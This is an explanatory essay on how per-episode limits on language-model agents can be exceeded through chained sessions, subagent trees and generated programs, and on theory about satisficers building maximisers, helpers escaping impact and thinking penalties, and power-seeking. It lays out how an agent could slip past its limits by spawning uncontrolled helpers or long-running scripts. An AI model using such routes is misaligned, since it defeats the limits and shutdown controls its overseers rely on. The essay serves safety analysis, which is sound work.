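# How agents limited to short episodes can pursue long aims: task decomposition, subagents and generated programs

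## What a limit on one call restricts and what it leaves free

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by writing text and by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files and running commands. The people who build and run these agents usually limit them. An agent may have to finish within fifty steps or fifteen minutes, or work with no more text in view than a shelf of novels would hold. Some limits keep costs down, and some come from the technical constraints of the model. In AI safety, a limit can also be protective, because an agent whose choices aim only an hour ahead seems to have little reason to make plans that take years.

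A limit of this kind usually applies to one run of the agent. The agent can run again and continue from its own notes, start other agents, or write programs that keep running after the agent has finished. How far a limit on one run also limits the whole system depends a good deal on what the limit counts.

### The agent loop

The model only takes in text and returns text, and one round of this is a *call*. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a model in this basic form as a stateless engine, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The rest of the agent is the *scaffold* (engineers often say "harness"), ordinary software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and decides whether to call it again.

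The scaffold begins by putting the user's request and a list of available tools into a text, and calls the model. If the reply asks for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a kit with which programmers build agents on the company's Claude models, starts from a request to fix the failing tests in a file:

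1. The model asks to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and returns three failures.
2. The model asks to read the file and its tests.
3. The model edits the file and asks to run the tests again. They pass.
4. The model reports the fix and asks for no tool, so the loop ends.

A *step* here is one call together with the tool actions it requests. An *episode* is one run of an agent, made of one or more calls, that ends when the task is done or a limit stops it. A cap of two tool-using steps would have ended this episode after the agent read the files but before it changed anything.

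Vendors use other terms, which conflict with each other. Anthropic calls a step a "turn". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the final reply from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. A limit of fifty turns therefore means fifty steps in Anthropic's usage but fifty full exchanges with the user in Bolin's.

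Even within one episode, the scaffold provides the continuity. Bolin explains that Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, so a forty-step episode is forty separate calls connected by a growing text. The loop that makes these calls doesn't have to contain a limit. The code listing in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) repeats for as long as the model keeps calling tools. A loop like this ends for any other reason only if someone adds a limit, and in Anthropic's kit both the step cap and the spending cap default to "No limit".

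### What each limit counts

| Limit | What it counts | Where it applies | What happens at the limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Context window | Tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model reads and writes | One call | The scaffold must shorten the text before the next call |
| Output limit | Tokens that the model writes | One call | The reply breaks off |
| Step or turn cap | Calls that request tools | One episode | The scaffold stops the loop |
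| Timeout | Elapsed time | One command, call or episode, as the builder chooses | The scaffold ends the command or the run |
| Search depth | Moves ahead that a planning program examines | One decision | The program estimates the value of the positions it has reached |
| Planning horizon | Future time or steps whose outcomes affect the choice | One decision or one episode | Later outcomes carry no weight |

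Token limits are now large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. An episode can continue after the window fills, because Anthropic's kit and Codex both *compact* a conversation that grows too long, replacing the older part with a shorter version. This can lose detail. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request.

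The idea of search depth comes from older planning programs. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead can play a game of a hundred moves because it runs a new search at each move. Any information it has about the distant endgame is in the formula it uses to score positions.

The planning horizon is a different kind of limit from the others in the table. A step cap restricts what an agent can do in one run, while a planning horizon restricts what it aims for. An agent with fifty steps may spend all of them preparing for something next year, and an agent with unlimited steps may care only about its next reward. Evidence of one limit is therefore not evidence about the other, though it is easy to assume that an agent has short aims because it runs briefly.

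A limit also has to cover the code path where the work repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from bisheng, an open-source project. Whenever the model requested a web search, wrapper code added the result to the message history and called the model again, with no cap or timeout on the repetition. The whole loop looked like a single model call to the rest of the program, so a step cap outside the wrapper would presumably have counted it as one step.

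### Three routes to a long aim

If an aim takes longer than an episode, something other than the current call has to hold it. There are three common arrangements.

The simplest way to pursue a long aim through short episodes is to run them in sequence and join them through *persistent state*, meaning files, notes, tests, task lists or running processes that outlast one episode. An engineering post from Anthropic on long-running applications describes an early design in which one agent broke a product description into a task list and a coding agent then worked through it one feature at a time, leaving files for the next session. The list records what is needed to build the whole product, so each coding session needs only the next item and enough notes to start on it. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* logs every event and stores the log outside both the context window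 and the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

Stored text has no effect until a later call includes it. *Memorix* (2026) points out that ordinary files in a workspace enter the context only when the agent reads them. A sequence of episodes therefore needs something to start the next episode and something to direct the agent to the notes. A person or a timer can start the episode. Anthropic, for example, offers "routines" that run a session on a schedule.

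A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent in its kit normally begins with a fresh context, although a "fork" begins with a copy of the parent's conversation. A subagent with a fresh context may load the project's standing instructions, but the parent passes it only the text of one prompt and gets back only its final message. The parent keeps the long aim and gives the subagent a piece of it. For example, a subagent can list every place where a program uses an old database without being told that the company plans to replace the database. Subagents can start other subagents, so that, in Anthropic's words, "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents".

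The remaining route is a *generated program*, which is code that the model writes and the scaffold or operating system then runs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* documents a version in which Claude writes a script and separate software executes it outside the conversation. One suggested use is to run a program that checks code for errors, have agents fix whatever it reports, and repeat until the check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. The loop and its stopping condition encode the aim. The script's variables hold the intermediate results, and the model that wrote the script receives only the final answer. Such runs can last hours or days, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*.

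That script still calls models, but other generated programs never do. For example, a scheduled job that checks a price every minute and places an order keeps running after the episode that produced it has ended. It uses no tokens and takes no steps, so a cap on either doesn't limit it. I therefore think per-episode limits are weakest against generated programs.

### The arithmetic of sequences and trees

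Suppose an agent is capped at 50 steps per episode. If 2,000 episodes run in sequence, each starting from the previous episode's notes, the system can take 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 steps without any episode exceeding the cap.

Now let each agent start 5 others, down to three levels below the first. The tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents and allows 156 × 50 = 7,800 steps. In general, if each agent starts $b$ others and the tree has $d$ levels below the root, the number of agents is

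$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1},$$

for any $b$ greater than 1. This growth is called *fan-out*, and depth matters most in it. Three levels is the default in Anthropic's kit. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation of another agent program, gives a default depth of five and a default of five active children per agent. Those two settings together admit 3,906 agents at once, or 195,300 steps at 50 steps each.

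Even that figure doesn't limit the total over time, because the setting counts only *active* children, and an agent whose helper has finished may start another. Anthropic's default of 20 subagents running at once also slows a large tree down without limiting how many agents it eventually contains.

Sequences and trees also suit different tasks. If every parent in the 156-agent tree starts its five helpers together, the longest chain of dependent steps is 4 × 50 = 200. The tree can read a thousand documents quickly, but it cannot carry out a procedure of 7,800 steps that must be done in order. The sequence of 2,000 episodes can in principle carry out such a procedure, though it will take far longer to run than the tree.

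An agent's step limit doesn't bound the total work if the agent can launch a script. Four lines are enough to read the task list, start an agent on the first open item, wait for it to finish, and go back to the beginning. Writing and launching the script may take two of the original agent's 50 steps, and the loop may then run forever unless something outside stops it. Anthropic's workflow software limits each run to 1,000 agents, which would still allow 50,000 steps if each agent had 50.

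All these figures are upper bounds on activity. If each episode in the sequence spends ten steps rereading notes, rereading uses 20,000 of the 100,000 steps. A mistake in the notes also passes to every later episode.

The 50 in these examples is a limit per episode, and the total can keep growing because nobody has limited the number of episodes. Products often make it easy to run more, for good reasons. When an agent in Anthropic's kit reaches its step cap, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and pays for it) can resume the session with a higher cap. A subagent that stops at its cap returns partial work and can also be resumed. The kit's spending cap, by contrast, is a *whole-tree budget* for one query, a single allowance that covers an agent and everything it starts. Once spending reaches the cap, the software refuses to start more subagents and stops those still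 running in the background.

### Ability, reason and initiative

Counting steps shows only whether a system can exceed the limit on its parts, not whether the agent has any reason to. A model might be able to start a thousand helpers without having any aim they would serve. Some theorists argue that even a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set threshold, could have reason to build a helper that maximises expected value. That argument needs premises about what the agent wants, which can't be derived from the number of steps.

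Extensions also differ in who or what starts them. In Anthropic's kit, Claude decides when to start subagents and how many. In a scheduled routine, a timer starts each session on a person's instructions, and the model in one session may have no information about later ones. The builder of a scaffold can also write a loop that restarts the agent whatever the model outputs. All three produce long-running systems, but they call for different remedies, since changing the model's training would do little to stop a timer from starting new sessions.

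Most task splitting is ordinary engineering that everyone involved intends. In the Anthropic post on long-running applications, the engineer asked for a program for making video games. A single agent produced one in which the game did not respond to the controls. Three agents, one each for planning, building and testing, worked through a 16-feature plan in ten stages and produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. With a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the stages, expecting the model to work without them. This kind of splitting makes up for what a model cannot yet do in one go, and it is little evidence about whether the model has long-term goals.

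The evidence on these matters is of four kinds. A philosophical argument can show that an agent with certain preferences would have reason to extend itself, but not whether any existing model has those preferences. Theorems about what short calls can compute together usually assume that each call does its part correctly or fails at a known rate, which is uncertain in practice. Experiments measure how reliably calls do their parts, on tasks where somebody can check the steps. The researchers have often split the task themselves, so a high score need not mean that a model would have found the split, or tried to. A demonstration proves that something worked once, but may leave out the failed attempts.

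Product documentation is reliable on what the software permits and on its default settings, which change from version to version, but it contains almost nothing about how people use the software. Incident reports are the most relevant to the worry that motivates the subject, because they show that a loop or a tree of agents did get out of control on some occasion. They seldom show how often this happens, and a record of which processes ran may not show whether the model, the builder's code or the operator's instructions started them.

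## The argument that a satisficer has reason to build a maximiser

Theorists have mostly used idealised agents to study whether an agent has reason to extend itself. Such an agent gives every outcome a *utility*, a number that measures how good the outcome is. It judges an action by its *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.

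Satisficing began as an account of how people choose. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She decides that the room must cost less than $150, lie within five miles, have at least three stars and include breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets these criteria. She doesn't care whether that room costs $149 or $1, so she may miss a bargain, but she avoids a long search.

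Satisficers appealed to people working on AI safety because such an agent might stop. A paperclip maximiser has a use for every factory and every tonne of steel it can get, because one more paperclip always raises the total. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips meets it once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then doesn't need to acquire more steel or keep recounting the ten it has.

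### Armstrong's inequality

The paperclip example comes from Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, went on to argue that this safety disappears if the agent can rewrite itself. The argument starts from an inequality, where $U$ is the utility and $E$ the expected value:

$$E(U \mid \text{some agent maximises } U) \;\ge\; E(U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U)$$

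A maximiser makes each decision in the way that gives the highest expected $U$. A satisficer sometimes settles for less, so its expected $U$ is no higher than a maximiser's. Armstrong allowed one exception, when other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

A satisficer with a plan that would reach its threshold could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to the maximiser. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, as it would be for an agent that already improves its own code, rewriting is easier. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have managed to ban every version of this strategy.

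Let $M$ be the left side of the inequality, $S$ its right side and $t$ the threshold.

- If $t \le S$, staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser both reach the threshold.
- If $S < t \le M$, only becoming a maximiser reaches it.
- If $t > M$, neither does.

Whenever staying a satisficer would reach the threshold, becoming a maximiser would too. But the inequality doesn't show that a satisficer would choose the easier option, because a threshold on expected utility gives no weight to ease. Ease matters only if the agent considers easy plans first or if effort reduces its utility.

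One reader doubted the inequality because a satisficer might rightly prefer cautious strategies, such as not buying a lottery ticket that is a good bet on average. Armstrong replied that a satisficer can be more cautious, and that this caution is what makes it worse at raising expected utility. That reply seems right. The argument is weaker in its exception for penalties. Another reader suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. If people watch for maximisers and shut them down, $M$ can fall below $S$, and the satisficer then has a reason to stay as it is.

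### The game show

A reader called BruceyB gave a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns those down.

As a satisficer, Sally will take the 9 when the host offers them, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore

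$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5.$$

If she becomes a maximiser first, she will turn down the 9 and take the 10, which gives

$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9.$$

Only the second figure reaches the threshold, so Sally rewrites herself before the coin lands.

The problem arises because Sally chooses one move at a time. Once she has won, 9 paperclips are good enough, but planning to take them makes her expected total at the start too low. If she refuses them with probability $p$, her expected total is $8.5 + p/2$, which reaches 9 only when $p = 1$. Choosing between the two prizes with equal probability would give her 8.75, which is still too low. The example works only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a lower threshold she could stay as she is, and with a higher one even the maximiser would fail.

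BruceyB was answering a reader who had asked why a satisficer couldn't act like a maximiser without rewriting itself. Sally could do so if she chose a complete plan at the outset and kept to it. "Refuse the 9" is then the plan that reaches her threshold. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that such a satisficer would already behave as a maximiser. A further reply limited that conclusion by noting that when several plans reach the threshold, the agent can still choose among them in its old way. Armstrong added that an agent unsure whether it could work out every plan in advance might rewrite itself as a precaution.

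The result changes if Sally's utility stops rising at 9, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her. Staying as she is still gives 8.5. Becoming a paperclip maximiser now gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 9, which is also 8.5, and no policy does better with this cap, so she no longer has a reason to change.

### What counts as a satisficer

The cap makes Sally a different kind of agent, and much of the discussion under Armstrong's post turned on which kind deserves the name.

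Armstrong's satisficer has a threshold on *expected* utility. One reader contrasted this with an agent that maximises a capped utility, using the example of a bet with one chance in $10^{100}$ of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so a satisficer that wants an expected 9 would accept the bet. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, the bet is worth only $9 \times 10^{-100}$, and the capped maximiser would do far better to make nine paperclips.

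The capped agent is more sensible about long shots, but it is still a maximiser and may never stop. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on designs that try only moderately hard (also called "soft optimization"), illustrates this with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 chance, so the AI can always use more resources to make success slightly more certain. *Mild optimization* therefore considers a threshold on expected utility, such as 0.95, an improvement, because it at least permits the agent to stop.

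A third proposal in the discussion was an agent whose goal is to keep its expected number of paperclips within a middle range, say between 8 and 11. It would not become a maximiser that was likely to exceed that range.

An agent may also settle for less because looking further would mean giving up something else. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker distinguishes Suzy, who doesn't much care about getting as much of the good as she can, from Mary, who does care but sometimes takes less because the better option would require giving up something else. Tucker calls Suzy a satisficer. The hotel guest could be like either of them. If she is like Mary, she will settle for less only as long as searching further means giving up something else.

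The game show gives different answers for the four:

| Kind of agent | If Sally stays as she is | If she becomes a paperclip maximiser | Reason to change? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Threshold of 9 on expected paperclips | 8.5, which is too low | 9, which is enough | Yes |
| Maximiser of paperclips capped at 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | No |
| Expected paperclips between 8 and 11 | 8.5, inside the range | 9, inside the range | No, and no reason against it |
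| Paperclips minus the cost of waiting for the second prize | She waits if it costs less than one paperclip | She waits whatever it costs | No |

The third row shows that a middle range protects against a maximiser only when the maximiser could overshoot it. If the second prize were 20 paperclips, changing would give Sally an expected 14, and she would have good reason not to change.

Armstrong and one of the critics eventually agreed that they had been arguing about the meaning of "satisficer". One kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser, and the kind with a bounded utility function is already one.

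### An acceptable option and a preferred one

The title of Armstrong's post says that satisficers *want* to become maximisers. That is fair in the game show, where nothing else reaches the threshold. When the agent can reach the threshold without changing, becoming a maximiser is only one of its acceptable options.

Armstrong's *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017) traces this to the difference between > and ≥. If one policy has a strictly higher expected utility than another, a maximiser has to choose it. A satisficer always finds the better policy at least as acceptable as the worse one, but may choose either if both pass its threshold. It can therefore maximise without breaking its own rule, whereas a maximiser would break its rule by settling for the worse policy.

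A satisficer's choice among acceptable plans then depends on how it breaks ties, which its threshold doesn't determine. If it takes the acceptable plan with the highest expected utility, it behaves like a maximiser whenever it can reach the threshold. If it chooses at random, the result depends on what proportion of the acceptable plans involve a maximiser. If 1% do, the chance of choosing at least one such plan is 1% for a single decision, but $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, over a hundred independent decisions. A change into a maximiser would also tend to be permanent, because turning back into a satisficer will seldom be a maximiser's best move.

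A satisficer is often indifferent between plans, whereas a maximiser rarely is, because two plans seldom have exactly the same expected utility. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 has no preference between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomical number, since both options pass the threshold, although one reader expected it to prefer the certain 20. It also doesn't care whether it will *remain* satisfied. Adding that requirement doesn't help much, according to a reply in the same discussion. An agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there, so that it would never learn anything that lowered its expected utility.

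By 2015 Armstrong had come to regard this indeterminacy as the main problem. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything and press the button on the way, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these meet the threshold, which does not define the "minimum necessary" that people imagine a satisficer does.

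The claim in the title therefore covers two different dangers. In the game show, the agent's own standard drives it to become a maximiser, while in the button case it might become one by accident. The likelihood of that accident depends on design details that the theory does not specify.

A disagreement over terms reflects the same split. *Mild optimization* calls satisficing "reflectively consistent", meaning that the agent approves of its own way of choosing, but not "reflectively stable", because the agent may approve of other ways too. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, denies that satisficing is even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximiser. The game show is such a situation for an agent that chooses move by move. An agent that commits to whole plans would have no need to change there, so the description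 in *Mild optimization* fits that agent better.

### A helper that carries on

Tim Tyler, who also commented on Armstrong's post, thought it had put the problem in the wrong place. In Tyler's version, the satisficer itself doesn't change. A simple and effective way for it to reach its threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as possible. The satisficer stops once it has what it needs, but the helper may carry on unsupervised.

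Suppose a satisficer needs 100 tonnes of ore. It builds a digging machine and programs it to dig as much as possible, which is simpler than specifying when to stop. Once it has 100 tonnes, the satisficer is content and has no reason either to keep the machine running or to switch it off. Another reader pointed out that the helper doesn't have to be a maximiser to do harm, because a machine that merely makes paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous.

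Tyler dated the point to an essay of 2009. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, asks what it would take to build a very capable agent that doesn't mind being switched off, and one of the difficulties is deciding what counts as the agent. It may have built other machines or hired subcontractors, and switching off the original leaves them at work. Tyler's remedies were to make the agent count the machines it builds as parts of its own body, to have it track its subcontractors and tell them to stop, and to put it into a quiet state before the switch-off, in which its utility depends on no longer doing its earlier work. Tyler thought that these steps would leave some risk but work fairly well. They all require the agent to keep track of what it has started. (Whether a limit on the agent itself can do the same job is a more general problem, which also affects penalties on thinking.)

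Tyler's version requires less than Armstrong's, because the agent doesn't have to be able to rewrite itself or fall short of its threshold without help. Both versions require that the agent's options include a suitable maximiser or helper. An agent that can only accept or reject a loan application has no such option. An agent that can write and run programs may have one, but it must also be able to build a competent program and aim it at the right goal. If the program would most likely crash or pursue something else, building it may not meet the agent's threshold.

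Assuming those abilities, the inequality shows that a threshold on expected utility won't by itself stop a satisficer from building a maximiser. Whether a satisficer will usually build one also depends on what other plans are acceptable and how it chooses among them.

### Designs that try to exclude the maximiser

If the threshold leaves too much open, a designer can try to specify the rest. Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) lists properties that a safe version should have. It should not effectively help an agent that maximises the same utility, or effectively resist one that minimises it. Its existence should make little difference to agents with other goals. The first property is meant to rule out building a maximiser. The list describes the desired behaviour but gives no method for producing it. One reader objected that an ordinary satisficer would use all its resources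 against a minimiser that threatened its ability to meet the threshold. Armstrong agreed that such behaviour should be avoided, and said that the post followed the intuitive idea of a satisficer more than the formal one.

Another reader suggested fixing the order in which the agent considers its options. A satisficer then consists of a utility function, a threshold and a sequence of proposals, and takes the first proposal that meets the threshold. If the sequence runs from least to most effort and side effects, an agent that has to dim a room will try the curtains long before it considers a satellite to block the sun. This would settle which option the agent takes, but most of the safety would then come from the ordering. Ranking by effort alone could make things worse, because a short program that builds a maximiser might come before a long and harmless plan.

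In 2017 Armstrong returned to the idea of a middle range with the *doubly bounded satisficer*, which acts to keep its expected utility between a lower bound $q$ and an upper bound $r$. It generally won't turn itself into a maximiser, which might end up above $r$, or into a minimiser, which might end up below $q$.

Its behaviour can be strange. Let the agent see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it picks as its utility. Always picking the higher number gives an average of 2/3, and picking at random gives 1/2. If the bounds lie very close to 2/3, the agent has to maximise after all, since 2/3 is the most it can get. If they lie close to 1/2, picking at random will do. Armstrong also describes an in-between policy, which picks the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise picks at random. The post gives its average as 19/48, but that can't be right,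 since the policy never does worse than picking at random. The correct sum is

$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac56 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac{25}{48}.$$

The slip doesn't affect Armstrong's point that an agent with narrow bounds around such a figure could follow a policy that corresponds to no natural form of maximising.

The upper bound is also easy to get around. An agent that needs an expected utility near 0.5 could build a maximiser capable of reaching 1 and flip a coin to decide whether to switch it on. The average is then 0.5, as required, but there is a 50% chance that the maximiser is running. Armstrong recognised that mixing an extreme policy with an inefficient one defeats the design, and concluded that the design wasn't really any better than a satisficer.

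*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), avoid the problem in a different way. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, and picks at random from, say, the best 1% of that distribution. This can make any one action at most 100 times as likely as it was. If the base distribution gives building a maximiser a chance of one in a million, the chance that the quantilizer will build one is at most one in 10,000 per choice. A plain threshold gives no such guarantee. However, the protection depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens as the agent makes more choices.

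The more recent *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a set of acceptable results, such as ten oranges or apples at no more than €1 each. At each step, the algorithm chooses an action and sets a new target for every situation that might follow, so that the expected totals stay within the original set. Many policies usually qualify, and the algorithm can choose among them by safety criteria, which serve as a deliberate rule for breaking ties. The guarantee holds for finite environments that the agent has a model of and in which no state recurs. It covers only the expected totals, so avoiding a dangerous helper would depend on whether the model includes such helpers and whether the safety criteria count against them.

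Dima and colleagues also observe that targets like these arise naturally when a planner with a larger goal assigns subtasks. The planner may be a maximiser even though each part below it only has to do well enough. So even if every component of a system is a satisficer, the system as a whole may not be one.

### Seeking power without building a maximiser

In 2021, Alex Turner gave a different reason for doubting satisficers, which doesn't depend on their building anything. Turner's satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, among the outcomes (strictly, lotteries over outcomes) that reach its threshold. Suppose the outcomes are a cherry, an apple and a banana, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 8. The agent takes the cherry under two of the six possible assignments of utilities, and the apple or the banana under the other four.

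This is only a counting argument, but it matters when the larger group of outcomes requires power. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either of two other endings. Most assignments of utility then favour survival. They also favour keeping options open more generally, because an agent with more power can bring about more outcomes. The proof covers any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, so it would also cover the doubly bounded satisficer. Turner's post about the paper, which has the same title, includes satisficers, as Turner had formalised them, among the designs covered.

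The theorem compares versions of a utility function that differ only in which outcome gets which number. It doesn't give the probability that a particular satisficer will seek power. Designers don't choose utility functions by shuffling numbers among outcomes, so estimating that probability would require knowing which functions they are likely to choose.

The agent must also be able to reach the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing such games, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could have directed it to anything outside. A program that explores better can be directed to many more places, and only such a program tends to leave the room.

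## Why limits on an agent's own thinking or horizon may not bind its helpers

A satisficer that builds a maximiser still obeys its own threshold, because the threshold applies only to the satisficer. Armstrong came to treat this as one case of a wider problem. In the 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard*, he imagines an AI that must achieve a goal with a fixed number of computer cycles. The AI can comply by using a few of them to create a second agent with the same goal and no limit. A limit on energy fails in the same way, and an AI confined to a sealed computer can stay there while it plans an unsealed copy of itself.

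Like the satisficer with Tyler's digging machine, the first agent has no reason to shut down what it has built. Even a goal of switching itself off when the job is done wouldn't give it a reason to, because that goal covers only the agent itself.

### What counts as the agent

A designer could forbid helpers, or count their work as the agent's own, but both rules need a definition of a helper. Armstrong asks whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate, or a pile of rocks with water running through it that happens to work as a slow computer. The best definition Armstrong could find was a reactive intelligence that can plan. Such an intelligence would divert a meteor heading for Earth, so a designer could test for helpers by checking whether big natural events would still have their usual effects.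 But an agent that has to pass this test can build a helper that ignores meteors. Armstrong's follow-up of January 2016, *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis*, makes the general point that any flaw in the definition gives the agent a reason to build a helper that falls just outside it.

One reader of the 2015 post thought it would be easier to ban only helpers of superhuman intelligence. Another asked how such a ban would work, and whether it would act on the AI's motives or its physical surroundings, but got no real answer.

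The boundary is unclear even within one agent, because its own reasoning can create intelligent subsystems. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they act in, points out that such an agent must either reason without creating these subsystems or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. In ordinary software, a scaffold that starts every subagent itself can record which agent requested it and count its usage against the parent's budget, and practical budgets rely on this. Armstrong's examples are harder because the helper may be created in a way that nobody records.

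### A penalty that the helper escapes

Armstrong put more hope in limiting an agent's influence on the world, whether direct or through a helper. One way is an *impact penalty*, which lowers the agent's score when it changes the world or gains too much power to change it. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong tests several such penalties on a robot in a small grid.

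The robot moves one square per turn. It gets a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a blue button, and each turn of delay multiplies the value of that reward by $\gamma$, a number below 1. The designers don't want the robot to become better able to press a second, red button. When the robot is $d$ turns away from the red button, its power to press that button is $\gamma^d$. It starts 8 turns away and gets a penalty whenever its power rises above $\gamma^8$, which means whenever it is fewer than 8 turns away.

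A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. The long way round takes 28 turns, so under a heavy penalty the best the robot can do alone is $\gamma^{28}$. However, the parts for a second robot lie nearby, and the second robot can go down the short corridor in 9 turns. If building it takes $k$ turns, the reward is worth $\gamma^{k+9}$, which is better than $\gamma^{28}$ whenever $k$ is below 19. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and three turns of building, the comparison is

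$$0.9^{28} \approx 0.05 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

The helper passes right beside the red button without causing a penalty, because the formula depends on how quickly the *first* robot could reach the button, and that robot is still 8 turns away.

This works only if the first robot can't direct the helper. If the helper obeyed when the robot shouted "go south", the robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, and that would be penalized as the robot's own power. The rule therefore rewards the robot for building a helper it doesn't control, which means that people couldn't stop the helper by giving orders to the first robot. The helper can be *able* to press the red button, but it must still avoid doing so, because if it was going to cross the button, the first robot would only have to wait for the press and would be penalized.

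A different version of the penalty, which compares each turn with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing on that turn, fails more completely. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, so the two cases are identical and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. Only building the helper could cause a penalty, and Armstrong avoids that by programming the helper to wait two turns before it acts.

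Penalties on changes in the world work better when they use a fixed baseline, a world in which the agent never acted. A broken vase then counts as broken no matter who broke it. In the comments, one reader asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and noted that people handle such cases with complicated rules that take Carl's age into account. Another replied that responsibility is a distraction when measuring impact. Armstrong's results partly support the second reader, since the penalties that helpers defeat most easily refer to a particular agent's power.

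The robot may not need a helper. If it can disable its own steering, it can walk straight down the short corridor, because it never becomes able to turn towards the red button.

### Paying to think

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) considers a limit on an agent's thinking. If the agent's computation is part of the world, its utility function can penalise that computation. Kinniment hopes that a maximiser with such a penalty would search less hard for the best plan and so behave more mildly.

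Kinniment illustrates this with a machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs $c$ and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy as many as they like but can cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is $x$, another ticket improves on it by

$$\int_x^1 (u-x)\,du = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2}$$

on average. Buying another is worthwhile only if this is more than $c$, so the player should stop once $x$ exceeds $1-\sqrt{2c}$. At a price of 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. The player then buys five tickets on average, spends 0.10 and cashes in a ticket worth about 0.90, for a net gain of 0.80. If tickets were free, the player would go on buying until the best one was practically 1.

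In the agent's case, the tickets are plans and the price is the computation needed to find and evaluate one. The agent takes the first plan above a threshold, as a satisficer would, but the threshold is the one that maximises the total after subtracting that price. Kinniment suggests that such an agent might have no reason to change how it chooses, since it is already a maximiser.

An agent that is penalized for thinking has a reason to avoid the penalty. If the rule covers only the agent's own computation, the agent can have the thinking done elsewhere. A commenter on the post expected it to build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment agrees that a rule without loopholes would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write. The rule would have to count the thinking of delegates and successors against the agent, but not all the thinking that humans will ever do.

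Kinniment's more original idea is that a rule with a loophole might still make the agent less likely to find it. At the first step the agent hasn't delegated anything, so the rule still penalizes it for every plan it considers. If many harmless plans are good enough, it will probably take one of them before it considers delegating. An agent that could think without penalty would search until it found the loophole.

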